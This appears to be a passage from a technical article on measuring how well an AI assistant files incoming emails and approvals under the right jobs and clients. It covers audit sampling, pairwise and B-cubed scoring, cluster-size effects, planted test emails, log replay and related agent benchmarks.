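An auditor who checks only attached events can find that Lund's approval went to the wrong job, but will miss the school's question in event 7, because the assistant didn't attach it to anything. To find errors like that one, the auditor has to check the events that the system treated as new or unrelated.

Suppose the firm's agents set aside 2,000 such events. The auditor checks 200 and finds six that belonged to existing jobs, which suggests about 60 missed matches in total, with a range of roughly 22 to 128. If the 79 wrongly attached events each belonged to another existing job, they count as missed matches too. The agents then found 9,921 of 10,060 true matches, a recall of 98.6%.

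This check is slower than checking an attachment because the auditor has to compare each event with every job it might belong to. If she uses the agent's own search tool to find these jobs, she will overlook the same ones the agent overlooked.

She can also look for signs that a missed match leaves behind:

- **Workstreams that somebody later merged.** If Lund combines two files for the hotel in June, the assistant probably should have attached the first message in the newer file to the older one.
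- **Duplicated questions.** The assistant may ask the school for a contract that the school has already sent. A search for similar questions to the same person will find many of these cases.
- **Replies nobody answered.** If a job has an open question to the couple, and an unattached email from the couple arrived the next day, that email may be the answer.

These searches will not find every missed match, because a client who gets no reply may telephone Lund or give up, and neither leaves a trace in the mailbox. The counts are therefore minimums. Like the hospitals' retract-and-reorder count, they can also change because people become better or worse at noticing mistakes.

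Between audits, the firm can track figures that it can calculate without knowing the correct answers. In the 2024 paper, Binette and colleagues suggest monitoring the average size of a group, the share of records linked to at least one other, and how often different groups contain the same name. If the share of events attached to existing jobs jumps from 83% to 91% on the day the firm changes models, the firm should check for false matches. The jump might also have a harmless cause, such as a week with few new enquiries.

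### Pairwise and B-cubed scores

Researchers who evaluate record linkage often score the groups a system produces rather than each decision it makes. Pairwise precision is the share of record pairs put in the same group that truly match. Pairwise recall is the share of truly matching pairs that the system puts in the same group.

B-cubed precision calculates what share of the events in each event's group, including the event itself, truly belong with that event, then averages these shares over all events. B-cubed recall calculates what share of the events that belong with each event are in its group, and averages in the same way.

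Suppose the practice has 12 events, eight for the hotel, two for the school and two for the couple's house, and the assistant misfiles one of the school's:

| School's event filed under | Attachments wrong | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1 of 12 | 78% | 97% | 85% | 92% |
| House | 1 of 12 | 94% | 97% | 89% | 92% |

The misfiled event forms eight false pairs under the hotel job but only two under the house job. Pairwise precision therefore falls much further when an event is wrongly attached to a job with many events, even if the consequences are the same. B-cubed precision is less sensitive to job size. *On the evaluation potential of quality functions in community detection* (2015) cites a comparison by Amigó and colleagues in which B-cubed was the only common measure to satisfy all their formal requirements.

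Precision alone is easy to maximise. An assistant that opened a new job for every email would have a B-cubed precision of 100% and a recall of 25% in this example. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) warns that reporting only the purity of the groups is misleading for this reason.

Both methods also ignore the groups' names, because they compare only how events are grouped. If the assistant filed all the hotel's events under the school and all the school's under the hotel, it would score 100% on every measure in the table but send every invoice to the wrong client. This matters more for agents than for statisticians because agents act on named jobs. An agent's operator should therefore use these scores only alongside the rates per attachment and per action.

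### Errors that gather in one workstream

A single average can also hide differences in how a system treats large and small jobs. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked language models whether a new supplier record belonged to the same French company as a list of verified records. They kept the new record the same and changed only the length of the list. When the new record came from a different company with a similar name, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted it 0.5% of the time with one verified record and 24.5% of the time with 16. It also accepted more records that did belong, with recall rising from 11% to 71%.

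An agent that behaved in this way would miss many events for new jobs and attach wrong ones to old jobs. Its average error rate would depend on the mix of jobs, so the firm should report error rates by file size. The usual summary score, F1, would not reveal the problem. In a test where records arrived one by one, showing the whole list instead of only the first record raised F1 for all six open models, even though precision for one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 0.74 to 0.61.

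False matches also led to more false matches. Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from another company, then offered a second record from that other company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 55.1% of the time, compared with 30.8% when all four records were correct. So if an auditor finds one of the school's emails in the hotel's file, she should search the rest of that file and correct any other errors. But she should count only the email from her random sample in the estimate, because the extra search looks where errors are likely.

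The size effect disappeared for Czech and Bulgarian companies whose records included a full address, which was usually enough to identify the company from a single record. Emails that quote an invoice number may be similarly safe, but a bare "go ahead" is more like the French records.

### Tests that are too small

A test with a handful of jobs will make an agent look better than it is. In a toy experiment, Binette and colleagues took a record-linkage system whose true precision was 52% and scored it on samples of correctly grouped records, as many benchmarks do. The measured precision was usually close to 100% and always above 80%. Most false links join people with similar names, and a small sample seldom includes both.

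An earlier report gave PatentsView nearly perfect precision on such benchmarks. After correcting for how the samples were drawn, the researchers estimated its precision at 79% to 91%, depending on the benchmark.

Lund's practice could make the same mistake by testing the assistant on five of its 40 jobs. If only two jobs are for the hotel, a random choice of five includes both 1.3% of the time (5/40 × 4/39). It would do better to sample emails and keep all 40 jobs as possible answers. If it also uses old emails to tune the assistant's thresholds, it should test the assistant on emails from different jobs. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) follows this rule by never putting records of the same entity in both the training and the test data.

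### Planted events

Doidge and colleagues describe two kinds of control for linkage, records that should have a match and records that should not. A practice can plant test emails of both kinds. One might be an approval from Lund's private address that belongs to the hotel's invoice, and another an enquiry from a stranger that resembles the school's job. Because the practice wrote the emails, it knows the right answers without relying on an auditor's judgement. It should run the test on a copy of the system that cannot send real mail.

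Timing affects how hard an event is to attach correctly, since a "yes" is harder to match to its question when two questions are open. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) controls this timing. A main agent gives parts of a task to helper agents and keeps working while they run. Software holds back each helper's result until the main agent has reached a chosen point. For example, an old price offer arrives only after the agent has saved a newer agreement.

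Each test event comes with a hidden list of what the agent must change, leave alone, avoid and check again. For Lund's planted approval, such a list might require the assistant to send the hotel's invoice exactly once and leave the school's alone. Half the score depends on how the agent responds and half on the final state, and the researchers report it separately from whether the whole task succeeded. Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100. They averaged 8.6 when an old message arrived a second time and the right response was usually to avoid repeating work.

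Planted events are useful for testing cases that are rare in the mailbox, but there are too few of them to establish a very low error rate. Even if the agent handles a hundred planted emails correctly, its error rate on similar emails could still be 3%.

### Replaying old logs

A practice can also feed last year's events, in their original order, to a new version of its assistant. When the assistant reads each event, the job list, email threads and saved memories must be as they were when that event first arrived. If Lund merged two hotel files in June, they should still be separate when the assistant reads an email from May.

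The person who writes the answer key can use everything that happened later. If Lund wrote "send it" and then "the hotel one, I mean", the second message shows which task the first belongs to. The assistant should receive the second message only after it has decided where the first belongs.

Running the replay twice helps show how many errors result from earlier mistakes. In the first run, the software corrects any wrong attachment before the next event arrives, and in the second, it leaves the mistakes in place. If the error rate is 1% in the first run and 3% in the second, earlier mistakes account for most of the errors in the second run.

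Replay becomes less realistic once the new assistant behaves differently from the old one. If it asks Lund a question where the old version guessed, the log won't contain her answer. The practice can still score the decision to ask, but somebody has to supply one before the test can continue.

### Hard cases

Ordinary mail contains few of the emails that cause the most trouble, so a test set needs extra examples of them:

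| Hard case | Test event | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Two jobs for one client | The hotel wants "the invoice" while its kitchen and roof invoices are both ready | Ask which one |
| Shared surname | A new client called Lund writes "Approved" | Don't treat it as Maria Lund's approval |
| Forwarded mail | The bookkeeper forwards Lund's approval of an earlier school invoice | Attach it to the school, but don't treat it as a new approval |
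| Reply after months | The couple answer a question from March in September | Attach it to the house, then check whether the question is still open |
| New task that resembles an old one | The school asks for a second extension in almost the same words as its first | Open a new job |

Each test case should be paired with a nearly identical one that has a different answer. For example, if the hotel's email mentions the kitchen, the assistant should no longer need to ask which invoice it means. Without these pairs, an assistant that always asked would do well on the first row. The competing job should also be as similar as possible to the correct one. Han and colleagues chose their wrong companies by searching for the closest names, which makes the test much harder than picking them at random.

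The practice should keep the test result separate from the assistant's everyday error rate. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20% of hard emails and 0.1% of easy ones. It will get about 10% of the test wrong if half the test emails are hard, but only about 0.5% of everyday mail wrong if 2% of that mail is hard.

### What agent benchmarks score

No agent benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 seems to directly score whether an agent attaches each incoming event to the right open task and the right principal. The 64 test cases for the Jarvis voice assistant checked whether a request changed the right task, but they had only one user. The study of shared logins counted actions taken in the wrong person's account, but it didn't test how agents sort incoming messages.

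*PM-Bench* (Zhang et al., 2026) comes close to measuring how often agents attach events to the wrong task. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene and chooses which tasks are now due from a menu of the day's open tasks and three distractors. The scenes contain the cues for 42 of the 83 planned tasks, while the others depend on the time or on information the agent has to look up. The agent therefore has to connect events with pending tasks, but the benchmark scores whether the task is due, not whose instruction the agent is following.

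Other benchmarks test related skills. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) includes a task in which an agent decides which staff member should handle a new support case, but not whether the message belongs to an existing case. *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in a changing environment by sending them notifications while they work. *Async-RBench* scores how an agent responds to a helper's result, but the agent already knows which task the helper was working on.

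Researchers could adapt GroupMemBench to test how well agents attach events. Yang and colleagues built it from about 120,000 synthetic workplace messages, and their software recorded each message's author, its project phase and, for replies, the message it answered. Researchers could hide the recorded links, deliver the messages one at a time and score how many links an agent restores.
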